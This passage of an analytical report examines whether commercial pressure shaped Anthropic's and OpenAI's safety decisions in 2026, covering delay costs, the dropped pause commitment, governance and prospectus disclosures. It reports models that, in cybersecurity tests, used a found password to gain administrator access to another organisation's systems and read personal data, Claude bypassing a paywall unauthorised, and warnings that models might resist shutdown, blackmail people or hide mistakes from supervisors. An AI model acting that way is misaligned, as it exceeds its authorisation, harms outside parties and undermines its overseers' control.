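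The loss would be much larger if the lab never caught up. If growth continued at 47% after a 90-day delay but started from the lower level, the lab would earn $25.0 billion in the following quarter instead of $36.7 billion, a further loss of $11.7 billion. Forecasters don't expect growth to stay that high, but a rival that launched a better model during the delay could still take customers permanently.

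A fall in the share price could outweigh all the lost sales. A 5% drop would take $79 billion off a company worth $1.58 trillion. Investors don't always punish delay, though. Anthropic's shares jumped on 30 November despite the news that it had postponed a training run.

A lab should compare these costs with the chance that extra testing prevents a failure. Suppose a bad failure would cost this lab a fifth of its annual sales, or $20 billion, which would reduce its profit by about $13.6 billion. A 60-day delay that cost $1.2 billion would pay for itself only if it reduced the chance of that failure by about nine percentage points. If the failure would also do $100 billion of damage to other people, a reduction of about one point would justify the delay for society, leaving aside what customers lose by waiting. For any reduction between one and nine points, the lab would make more money by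 releasing the model on schedule, even though it ought to delay.

### Does a lab have to sell at the frontier to influence it?

Anthropic's founders present the company's listing as a step towards reducing the risks of AI, according to Boston 25 News. The argument is that other companies will build powerful AI whatever any one lab does, and that a lab with the best models can study their dangers, set an example and be heard by governments. Staying at the frontier costs tens of billions of dollars a year, which only a large business can pay. If a lab gave up its customers, they would go to rivals who might care less about safety.

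Its supporters can point to some influence on other companies. Itbb reports that many modelled their safety frameworks on Anthropic's 2023 policy. Stratechery says Anthropic's mission helps it recruit researchers who worry about AI, which strengthens both its products and its safety work.

A lab's influence can also lead other companies to weaken their safety policies. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, argued that it no longer made sense to make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". GovAI, a research organisation, largely accepted Anthropic's reasons but warned that companies that had copied the policy might drop the commitment too.

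Race models give another reason for doubt, since a lab that joins the frontier to make it safer also adds a competitor. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, an extra team usually increases the danger, and in Gan's model, more labs make each one race harder. But neither model includes a lab that cares more about safety than its rivals do, as Anthropic claims to. A careful lab could still reduce the danger if its example and research outweighed the extra competition. Gan's results suggest that its example alone would not be enough, because when one lab slows down, its rivals slow down by less.

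Stratechery objects that Anthropic's safety policies so often suit its business. Keeping customers' data for 30 days may help catch attackers, but the data would also be valuable for training. Anthropic said it would not use it that way. In Stratechery's view, Anthropic's leaders sincerely believe their reasons, which is more worrying than cynicism because people who are sure of their good intentions can justify almost anything.

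The argument also makes it hard to say when a lab should ever give up sales for safety. If influence depends on staying ahead, any precaution that loses sales today reduces the lab's influence later, so the lab can always postpone the sacrifice until the next model. According to thezvi, Anthropic rules out slowing down alone in its prospectus and says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't develop AI that can improve itself. A lab with that plan has to keep competing even though it wants the race to slow down.

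Copied documents and speeches are weak evidence of influence because rivals can produce them with little effort. The evidence would be much stronger if a leading lab adopted an expensive precaution, such as a longer testing period, and its competitors did the same without a law or scandal forcing them to.

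## What do the labs' actual decisions show about commercial pressure?

Frontier labs have given up income for safety in some cases and loosened safety commitments in others. The most direct evidence of commercial pressure comes from the Anthropic employee who led the 2026 rewrite of its safety policy. He wrote that staff felt pressure to judge models less dangerous because the opposite finding would have hurt the company so much. The best evidence of restraint is that Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, risking far more business than the contract was worth. In none of the cases below is there evidence that a lab skipped a safety test to win a sale.

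Outsiders usually see a decision and the lab's stated reason, but not the discussion that led to it. A lab that holds a model back for three months may want to prevent misuse, but it may also lack the chips to run the model or hope to impress investors with the model's power. A policy change may follow a funding round even though staff had already been working on it for a year. The cases are most informative when it is clear what the lab knew and stood to lose, or when someone involved has described the arguments.

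### The end of Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required stricter safeguards once a model reached certain capabilities, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 applied to the models of the time, and ASL-3 added stronger protection against misuse and theft. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. If it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time, the policy required it to pause development and deployment.

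Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, contains no such commitment. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by GovAI, reports that Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections. But some tougher safeguards became recommendations for the whole industry, including a security standard meant to stop state-backed hackers from stealing a model.

Anthropic (2026) said its tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high. Governments had also acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and one company might be unable to meet the highest standards alone. The research institute RAND considers the strictest level of protection against theft "currently not possible".

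Critics suspect that money mattered more. The valuations in this timeline come from Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* (2026), a critical essay by a software engineer, and most of the policy dates come from the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Date | Safety policy | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | First version, with the commitment to pause | Worth about $4 billion |
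| February 2025 | Work towards version 3.0 begins | |
| September 2025 | Commitment still in place | Worth $183 billion |
| 12 February 2026 | | $30 billion round closes at a valuation of $380 billion |
| 24 February 2026 | Version 3.0, without the commitment | |
| 28 May 2026 | | $65 billion round at a valuation of $965 billion |
| 1 June 2026 | | Draft registration for the IPO |

These dates are weak evidence of a financial motive, as the essay concedes. Anthropic's valuation rose 95-fold while the commitment was in place, so investors evidently did not need Anthropic to drop it, though they may have assumed Anthropic would never act on it. Work on the rewrite also began long before the February round. Holden Karnofsky, who led it, says he started pushing for it in February 2025.

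A better reason to suspect commercial pressure is that keeping the promise was becoming more expensive every month. Karnofsky writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account published on the day of the change, that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next danger thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the required safeguards ready by then without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting sales so much that the effect would be similar. Meanwhile, Anthropic's run-rate revenue had grown from $9 billion to $19 billion in the first two months of 2026, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #163*.

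Karnofsky also says that under Anthropic's old policy, a finding that a model had crossed one of these thresholds could have been "extremely damaging to the company". He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the dangerous capabilities or that the safeguards were on track, though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls as a result.

His account of the pressure is credible because it reflects badly on his employer. His view that the judgements were still sound is harder to rely on, since he is defending a policy he helped to make work and outsiders can't see the discussions. Anthropic could have reduced the pressure by letting someone else decide whether a model had crossed a threshold, but it instead removed the burdensome consequence of crossing one.

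People also disagree about how much the old promise was worth. Williams and Freund point out that it always had an escape clause. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor without equivalent safeguards was about to pass a threshold. Karnofsky doesn't believe any frontier company would pause for long on its own because of such a policy.

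If he is right, Anthropic gave up a promise it would not have kept. But the promise still discouraged a risky release because, as Williams and Freund argue, a company that releases a model in breach of its own pause commitment attracts more scrutiny than one that publishes a report admitting to high risk.

The change may have mattered within months. Rijo reports that Anthropic warned in its November amendment to the prospectus that it might "imminently" meet its policy's definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. In version 3.0, the comparable threshold was a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic had defined one of the old policy's highest thresholds the same way. Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July, so the definition may have changed since. If it did not, the old policy could have forced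 Anthropic, in the month of its IPO, to choose between pausing and openly using the escape clause.

Anthropic had already revised one earlier promise before it came due. In 2023 it committed to defining AI Safety Level 4 (ASL-4) by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 because its evaluators thought the model might help novices build biological weapons. It had defined capability thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed warning tests it had promised, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to a revision from October 2024.

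Anthropic therefore broke no rule that was still in force, but twice it had removed a promise before having to keep it. A company would do that if it were under commercial pressure, or if it discovered that it had written some of its promises badly.

The same release shows that the policy could also cause real difficulties. ASL-3 required classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers. These sometimes blocked harmless work, so staff had to deal with customers' complaints and decide who should get an exemption. The cloud providers that sell Claude had to run the same safeguards. Karnofsky believes that without the policy, Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to misuse. He adds that staff who wanted to weaken a safeguard knew they would have to explain the change in the next safety report.

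### Selling models after they broke into outside systems

In 2026, four Anthropic models got into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. An outside partner's test environment was still connected to the internet by mistake, and the sessions lasted between 10 and 34 hours. In one case, an early version of a model kept working on an impossible task. It found a stored password, gained administrator access to another organisation's system, changed settings and read someone's personal data, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*.

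Anthropic told the affected organisations, suspended some cybersecurity tests and paused some riskier training exercises. It kept selling Claude and released Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Withdrawing every model would have cost about $1.4 billion a week, based on the run rate of $71 billion at the end of that month. Anthropic also had narrower options, such as restricting the models involved or delaying Opus 5.5.

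Anthropic blamed the misconfigured environment and said it had found no sign that the models had tried to evade oversight. In a letter to Congress, it wrote that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company later walked back that claim and that Amodei agreed it could have handled the matter better. In its September assessment, Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

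The letter to Congress is better evidence of commercial pressure than the continued sales. Anthropic had a commercial reason to blame a configuration error, which worries customers and lawmakers less than a model that ignores signs that it is doing harm. But it might also have written the letter before it had finished investigating, and it corrected the explanation before the IPO. Mint reports that Anthropic discloses in the first risk factor of its prospectus that its models have already behaved in misaligned ways.

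Continued sales don't show that Anthropic ignored a known danger to its customers. The models were doing hacking exercises, far removed from an insurer's claims work, and Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation. To show recklessness, critics would need evidence that the models on sale behaved the same way in ordinary use. One small piece of evidence is that, the day before it published its prospectus, Anthropic said Claude had bypassed a paywall without human authorisation to reach voter counts from the state of Georgia.

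OpenAI also paused some training after its models hacked Hugging Face, so both labs slowed their work on future models. Commercial pressure could explain why they did this instead of withdrawing products, which would have stopped income immediately rather than delaying it. The risk itself could also explain the choice, because the incidents exposed problems with how the labs trained and tested their models.

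### Revenue from customers who broke the rules

Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to have broken its usage policies or commercial terms. That works out to $1.66 billion to $2.33 billion. The Indian Express reports that the company keeps earning money from such customers while it investigates, then restricts or blocks them.

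Without that income, Anthropic's operating loss of $1.3 billion for the nine months would have roughly doubled, growing by $1.1 billion to $1.6 billion. This estimate uses the company's cost and fee rates from the first half of the year.

The estimate combines different kinds of violation, so it is unclear how much of this concerns safety. Mint says the violations probably include rival labs using Claude's answers to train their own models. Sostav's *Anthropic могла заработать до $2,3 млрд на нарушителях правил доступа к Claude* (2026), a Russian report, lists unauthorised resale and use in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, including Russia. The country restriction covers harmless uses, such as a Russian programmer writing a website with Claude, as well as dangerous ones, such as an attack on a power station.

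Anthropic says it takes time to detect violations. That is plausible, especially when it sells through resellers and cloud providers and may not know the end user. But a company that profits from delay has less reason to investigate quickly. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published how long it takes to block an account after the first warning sign, or how its speed differs between large and small accounts. Both would help show which explanation is right.

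Anthropic tightened its checks in August and September, and many Russian users lost their accounts in October. Its run rate still grew 14% that month, although it might have grown faster without the crackdown. Anthropic also had commercial reasons to act, since resellers can undercut its prices and rival labs can use its models' answers to catch up. The crackdown is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic puts safety ahead of sales.

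### OpenAI's code red

A competitor can quickly change a lab's plans. In December 2025, the month after Google released Gemini 3, Altman declared a "code red" and told OpenAI staff to focus on the core products. OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5.2, on 11 December.

The money at stake came mostly from consumers, who still provided more than half of OpenAI's revenue at the time. The order was also about which products to improve, so it doesn't show that OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 less thoroughly. To show that, one would need to know how long OpenAI had planned to test the model and whether it shortened the tests after Gemini 3 came out. A company can rush its product teams without changing its safety tests, but a rush does make it harder for a safety team to ask for another month of testing.

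### Limited access to Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found critical security flaws in every major operating system and browser. An attacker with the same model could have used those flaws before anyone fixed them. Anthropic gave around 40 companies access so that they could repair their software first, and later expanded the programme, called Project Glasswing, by about 150 organisations.

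Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June, and that it had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result, as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. The lost revenue is much harder to estimate, because Anthropic was growing extremely fast without a general release of Mythos.

When chips are scarce, a lab can lose much less by holding back a model than the model would have earned in sales. Anthropic already had more demand than it could serve, so some of the capacity for Mythos would have had to come from other Claude models. If, to use made-up figures, that capacity earned $10 million from the other models and would have earned $12 million from Mythos, Anthropic gave up $2 million by waiting.

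Tech Trenches mentions, without endorsing, an analysis arguing that Anthropic issued its warnings to raise its valuation before the IPO. A model too dangerous to sell is good publicity, but the flaws gave Anthropic a specific reason to wait, and the companies responsible for the software could check them. An attack using Mythos could also have hit Anthropic's own customers and led to lawsuits. It's therefore more likely that waiting served both safety and Anthropic's own interests than that Anthropic invented the danger.

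Despite the restricted release, an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day of the announcement through a contractor's account at an outside supplier. The breach is weak evidence about Anthropic's motives, but it reduces the safety benefit that Anthropic can claim in return for the lost sales.

### The delayed training run

In its October prospectus, Anthropic disclosed that it had postponed a new frontier model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by more than a month. It wanted to better protect the model's weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, from theft. On 30 November Amodei said the company had moved the start of pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The two statements appear to describe the same delay.

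Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees, including senior technical leaders, to safety and security projects, after moving dozens earlier. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American labs are often only a few months apart.

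Anthropic warned investors that such delays could postpone revenue and leave it behind competitors. If the model came out six weeks late as a result, Anthropic would lose an estimated $1.2 billion to $3.7 billion in sales, based on the method used earlier for delayed releases. Anthropic could reduce the loss by making up time later in the project.

Protecting the weights also serves Anthropic's commercial interests, because a thief could run the model without paying for any of the research. Delaying the training run may even have eased the chip shortage by leaving more capacity for customers. Moving staff from model development to safety is harder to explain commercially, since those employees could have been working on the next product.

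Tech Trenches raises the more basic objection that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when training begins. The products that brought in revenue also came out as usual. Opus 5.5 arrived in September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November, ten days before the IPO. Tech Trenches still concludes that Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That is sensible, and the prospectus does make it likely that the delay was real. It does not make it likely that the delay was long enough, or that Anthropic would accept a similar delay to a finished model.

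### The refusal of the Pentagon's terms

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for every lawful purpose, objecting in particular to mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that act without human control. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a "supply-chain risk", according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

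The direct loss was small, because the contract the Pentagon had awarded Anthropic in July 2025 was worth up to $200 million, or about 1% of Anthropic's run rate by the end of February 2026. The designation threatened much more, because companies that sell to the military might avoid an AI supplier that the Pentagon had labelled a risk. Anthropic told investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases, cancel them or ask for extra protection in their contracts, and could harm its reputation however the courts ruled.

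The courts have disagreed so far. In August a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic, finding that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals court panel upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

The refusal may have been a real risk even if it turned out to be profitable, because Anthropic could not have known in advance that its sales would hold up. Sceptics can point out that the refusal was good for the company's reputation, and its run rate rose from $19 billion at the end of February to $30 billion in early April. But coding agents were driving growth at the time, so the increase is weak evidence of the dispute's effect.

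Anthropic's refusal was narrower than some of the praise for it suggests, because the company gave up money to keep two specific limits, not to stay out of warfare. Marcus notes in *There are no heroes in commercial AI* that the military used Claude, through software run by Palantir, to help select targets both before and after the dispute began. Amodei accepted this as long as humans made the final decision. Marcus argues that people who review dozens of suggested targets an hour will come to trust the software too much.

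The case is still the best evidence that Anthropic will risk sales for a principle. Unlike Mythos, it had nothing to do with scarce chips, and outsiders can confirm both the refusal and the punishment. It is less useful for predicting release decisions, because refusing one customer doesn't slow the development of the next model, and competitors can't overtake Anthropic just by accepting the Pentagon's terms.

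Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in the same month. It would be hard to explain both decisions by saying that the company always puts safety first, or always puts money first. A pause would have halted the work that Anthropic considers essential to its influence, while the dispute put particular customers at risk. It may be easier for a lab to give up some sales than its place at the frontier.

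### Models kept inside the labs

Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that both Anthropic and OpenAI had internal models far more powerful than those on sale. Both companies had found these models hard to control in tests, and many employees no longer believed the companies could release their strongest models safely. The labs already have paying customers for better models, so holding them back probably costs a lot of money. But nobody has published an estimate of that cost, and the labs may not have enough chips to offer such models widely.

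A lab can also benefit from a model without selling it. If it keeps its best model for its own researchers, it gives up sales today but may develop the next model faster. thezvi considers self-improving AI the core of Anthropic's business plan. Judging whether a lab is showing restraint therefore requires knowing how it uses the model internally as well as when it sells it. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

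Anthropic has also said it is delaying the general release of some newer models until it has better classifiers to stop misuse. This decision is easier to interpret because Anthropic has stated a condition for release. If it sells the models before the classifiers improve, outsiders will have reason to suspect commercial pressure, provided they can find out how well the classifiers work.

OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request. The decision shows that OpenAI was willing to give up some early sales when the government wanted it to, but not what it would have done on its own. Refusing could also have been expensive, since the government had the power to force a withdrawal and used it against Anthropic in June.

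### What insiders say

In October 2026 Amodei argued publicly with Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, about whether Anthropic's record matched its reputation. Amodei listed decisions that he said had helped safety and cost the company money. Besides Mythos and the Pentagon dispute, they included support for California's AI safety law, strict filters on biology questions, and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Calvin's list included the dropped commitment to pause, the letter to Congress, and decisions to move faster, such as $500 billion in compute deals and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research.

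Amodei accepted some of the criticism but defended the policy revision as necessary flexibility. He regarded the compute deals and research spending as ordinary business. Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, agrees that the decisions on Amodei's list were expensive but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

The two lists can't show how often Anthropic chooses safety over money, because each man picked cases that suited his argument. Both lists probably also omit decisions where Anthropic considered a costly precaution and rejected it, since outsiders rarely hear about those. The lists are more useful for showing what Amodei considers normal. He thinks spending hundreds of billions of dollars on compute needs no special safety justification, but those contracts make every later delay harder to afford.

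In his essay of 30 November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also quotes him saying that many people join Anthropic because it is known for some responsible practice. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which he says makes other labs more interested in the practice. If he is right, restraint loses Anthropic some sales but also brings it skilled staff, so its leaders don't always have to choose between safety and commercial success.

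Former employees can speak more freely, but their knowledge may be out of date. Ivan Vendrov left the San Francisco area because he felt people there could no longer think clearly about AI. *Anthropic are the Good Guys* (Vendrov, 2026) describes a "fear-greed complex" that paralysed him at Anthropic three years earlier. Anthropic's revenue was only $41 million in 2023, so sales to large companies can't explain what he felt. Competition, the hope of future wealth and fear of the technology were evidently powerful before the labs had many business customers.

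Amodei has promised that Anthropic would stop if it could no longer build AI safely. Karnofsky thinks a pause by one company could be right in some circumstances, but he doesn't trust anyone to define them in advance. Whether Anthropic stops would therefore depend on what its leaders concluded at the time, under the kind of pressure Karnofsky described and with much more revenue at stake than in February 2026.

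## Can company structure, disclosure or shared rules protect safety decisions?

Anthropic's founders can delay a model even if outside shareholders object, but anyone else would struggle to delay one if the founders wanted to release it. OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release, and shareholders can't overrule the committee. Neither structure removes the fear that a rival will get ahead, so any remedy for that fear has to cover all the leading labs.

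### What a public benefit corporation owes the public

Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the company's charter. Anthropic's stated public benefit is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

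Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) note in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that neither the statute nor the courts explain how to balance these aims when they conflict. A board could delay a model for a year or release it on schedule and defend either choice.

Members of the public can't enforce the directors' duty to consider the public benefit, because directors owe it only to the company and its shareholders. If an attacker used Claude to disable a hospital's computers, the hospital might sue Anthropic for negligence, but it couldn't sue the directors for breaching that duty.

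Shareholders can sue over how directors balance profit against public benefit if together they own 2% of the company, a stake that would have been worth $19 billion at Anthropic's May valuation. For a listed company, Delaware law also accepts a stake worth $2 million, which is about 16,000 Anthropic shares at the 4 December price. Far more shareholders can therefore sue now that Anthropic is listed, including any who want more caution. They would probably lose, because courts rarely overturn decisions by informed directors with no personal conflict, and shareholders who sued over a costly delay would face the same obstacle.

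The legal form therefore removes most of the threat of lawsuits over lost profits. It allows a board to be cautious but rarely requires it to be.

### Who votes on what at Anthropic

Anthropic has five classes of shares, and only Class A is on sale to the public. Anthropic described them on the cover of its prospectus:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and staff | 49.9% of the vote on general matters | Yes |
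| F | A company formed by the seven founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Strategic partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The founders decide by majority how to vote their single Class F share, so any four of them control it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. The founders use this share to elect the directors the trust doesn't choose. Each founder also has 1.6% of the total vote through ordinary shares, according to Financial Express. If all seven agree, they have about 61% of the vote on general matters.

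Each founder's ordinary shares were worth about $30 billion on 4 December. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth in the company, but doing so won't reduce the Class F vote. That vote ends only after the number of founders in their joint company has stayed below three for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. If three remained, two of them could control 50.1% of the vote.

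The Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to have five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. They choose their own successors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes it as a "purpose trust", which serves a purpose instead of particular beneficiaries. No member of the public can therefore sue the trustees as a beneficiary. The original design let certain groups of long-term shareholders enforce the trust's terms.

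Anthropic's trust can change the board but can't dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes. In 2023, an Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap that the trust could not remove any employee (*After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*). Fried and Reiter also found no power to veto releases.

thezvi regards the trust as a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety. Its trustees in January 2026 support that view. They were the head of a global health charity, a former judge and a national security specialist. Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, had been one of the first trustees but was no longer among them.

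### A dispute over a profitable model

Suppose Anthropic finishes a new model in 2027, and its testers find that the model sometimes hides mistakes from the people supervising it. The directors chosen by the trust want another 90 days of testing. The founders think the existing safeguards are good enough. By the earlier estimate, the delay would cost $2.7 billion to $8.0 billion in sales.

Dario Amodei, as chief executive, can release the model unless the board stops him, so the directors need to learn the test results before the launch. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, which should help. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* names its members as Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Unlike OpenAI's, the committee isn't known to have the power to halt a release.

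The delay then needs the support of a majority of directors. According to Fried and Reiter, the trust had chosen four of the board's seven members as of April 2026: Narasimhan, Reed Hastings, Jay Kreps and Daniela Amodei. But Daniela Amodei is also a founder of Anthropic and its president. If she and the three directors not chosen by the trust opposed the delay, it would fail by four votes to three.

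The trust could try to replace her with someone who supported the delay. That might not be simple because, according to thezvi, one of the trust's seats is "trickier" than the others. Daniela Amodei also sits on the board's nominating committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on that committee, but it exempts Anthropic because the trust controls a majority of the board.

Before the listing, even four votes might not have been enough, because some decisions needed either five votes or the consent of a particular investor-appointed director. The agreement that specified those decisions was private, and such agreements usually end when a company goes public. If a similar rule still covered releases, four directors could refuse to approve a launch but couldn't order further testing on their own.

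If Anthropic's board ordered a delay and Dario Amodei refused, the directors could dismiss him, as most boards can. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to Gioino (2026) in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

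Anthropic's founders couldn't vote out the trust's directors on their own, because their 50.1% of the vote doesn't apply to those seats. But thezvi concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees would then have the deciding vote, and thezvi reports that each employee's voting power depends almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity.

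It is hard to predict which side they would take. A lower share price would reduce their wealth and their donations, but many joined because of Anthropic's concern about safety. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research.

The trust's directors would therefore probably get their 90-day delay only if many employees supported them, or if the founders gave in to avoid a public fight. A lawsuit or a vote on the trust's powers could take longer than the delay, which would favour whichever side got its way at first.

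If the founders want the delay and public investors don't, the investors can't force a release, because they have at most 49.9% of the general vote and no say over the trust's directors. Anthropic's structure protects a cautious decision much better when it comes from the founders.

The listing seems to have changed who can overrule the trust. Before it, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. Fried and Reiter call this a "kill switch" and think the threat of it would have stopped trustees from going too far. If thezvi is right, that power now belongs mainly to the founders and employees, so the threat to the trustees has shifted from investors toward the people they are supposed to oversee.

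### OpenAI's foundation and safety committee

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, so it needed the consent of the attorneys general of Delaware and California to restructure in October 2025. They insisted that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, keep control of the company. Fried and Reiter describe the resulting powers as of May 2026.

The foundation appoints every director of the company. Holders of two thirds of the other shares can remove up to a third of the board in any 12-month period, but the foundation can choose the replacements.

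OpenAI's charter is also stricter than Anthropic's. It requires directors to consider only the mission of ensuring that AI benefits humanity, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security issues. Anthropic's directors may always give some weight to profit.

The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require extra safeguards or halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own risk limits. The committee's chair can't sit on the company's board. In the hypothetical dispute, the committee could order the 90-day delay, and neither Altman nor the shareholders could formally reverse it. If the foundation replaced the committee's members to get the model released, the attorneys general could intervene.

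The directors are less independent than this structure suggests. Altman and nearly every other foundation director also sit on the company's board. Fried told Gioino that Altman had chosen the current board, and that its members were no more constrained than their predecessors in 2023. The committee isn't publicly known to have halted a release that management wanted.

The foundation also has a financial interest in OpenAI's success. It owned 26% of the company after the restructuring, with a right to more shares if the valuation rose far enough. A 26% stake would be worth $325 billion at OpenAI's latest valuation, though new share sales have probably reduced the foundation's percentage. Anthropic's trust has weaker powers but would not gain from a higher share price.

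OpenAI's listing could put pressure on the company to weaken its safeguards before it sells any shares. Fried said he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to change the 2025 terms because investors were offering too low a price. If that happens, changes to the committee's powers will be more revealing than changes to the mission statement. Fried didn't think it mattered much that OpenAI had removed the word "safely" from the statement, because the attorneys general still require the foundation to focus on safety.

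### Can mission guardians backfire?

Most critics of these structures expect the people guarding a company's mission to give in to investors, founders and staff. Fried and Reiter add that guardians can do too much and defeat their own purpose.

Their main example is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it accepted an independent board that could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the board announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Unilever lost billions of dollars of market value in the dispute that followed. In 2022 it gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel, against the board's wishes.

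Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI in 2023. The directors dismissed Altman at least partly because of safety concerns, but he stayed, and several researchers known for their concern about safety later left.

The 2023 crisis at OpenAI shows that a board's legal power to dismiss a chief executive may be of little use if the staff can leave with him. A narrower power to halt one release may be easier to use, because it doesn't force employees to choose between the board and their boss. However, two cases can't show how often guardians fail, and a political boycott has little in common with delaying a model for more tests. It is also unclear how much less safe OpenAI became.

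### What does listing change?

Investors could sue Anthropic for falsely claiming that a model had passed a safety test. But securities law doesn't stop a company from releasing a dangerous model after describing the danger accurately.

Regular financial reports also make delays more visible. If a six-week delay for extra tests cost Anthropic $1.2 billion in sales, the next quarterly figures would be lower, and analysts would ask why. No financial report would show the accident that the tests had prevented. Managers who worry about their reputation would therefore have a reason to avoid the delay, even though the founders' votes protect them from dismissal by shareholders.

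Founder control removes the serious danger that an investor who wanted faster releases could gather votes and replace part of the board. Anthropic told investors that its decisions might conflict with their "short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Investors who bought shares after that warning would find it harder to claim that Anthropic had misled them about its willingness to delay a model.

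Voting control protects the founders from shareholders' votes, but not from financial pressure. Anthropic has to pay for its compute whether or not it releases the next model, and its customers can leave for a better model elsewhere. A low share price would also make it more expensive to raise funds or pay staff in stock.

### The warnings in the prospectus

Anthropic devoted about 30% of its prospectus to risks. It told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that models might resist shutdown or blackmail people to stay in operation, CBS News reports. It also warned that AI that helps build its successors could pass on hidden flaws, and that new models might arrive too quickly for Anthropic to evaluate and safeguard them.

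These warnings don't commit Anthropic to anything. It could release a model without enough time for testing and point out that it had warned investors. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety. He called this a governance issue rather than an ordinary technology risk.

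thezvi thinks the warnings are too mild. In his reading, Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly, treats the problem of controlling AI as fairly ordinary, and plays down its willingness to bear real costs for safety. That would make sense for a company trying to look normal to investors, but it leaves them less prepared for an expensive delay.

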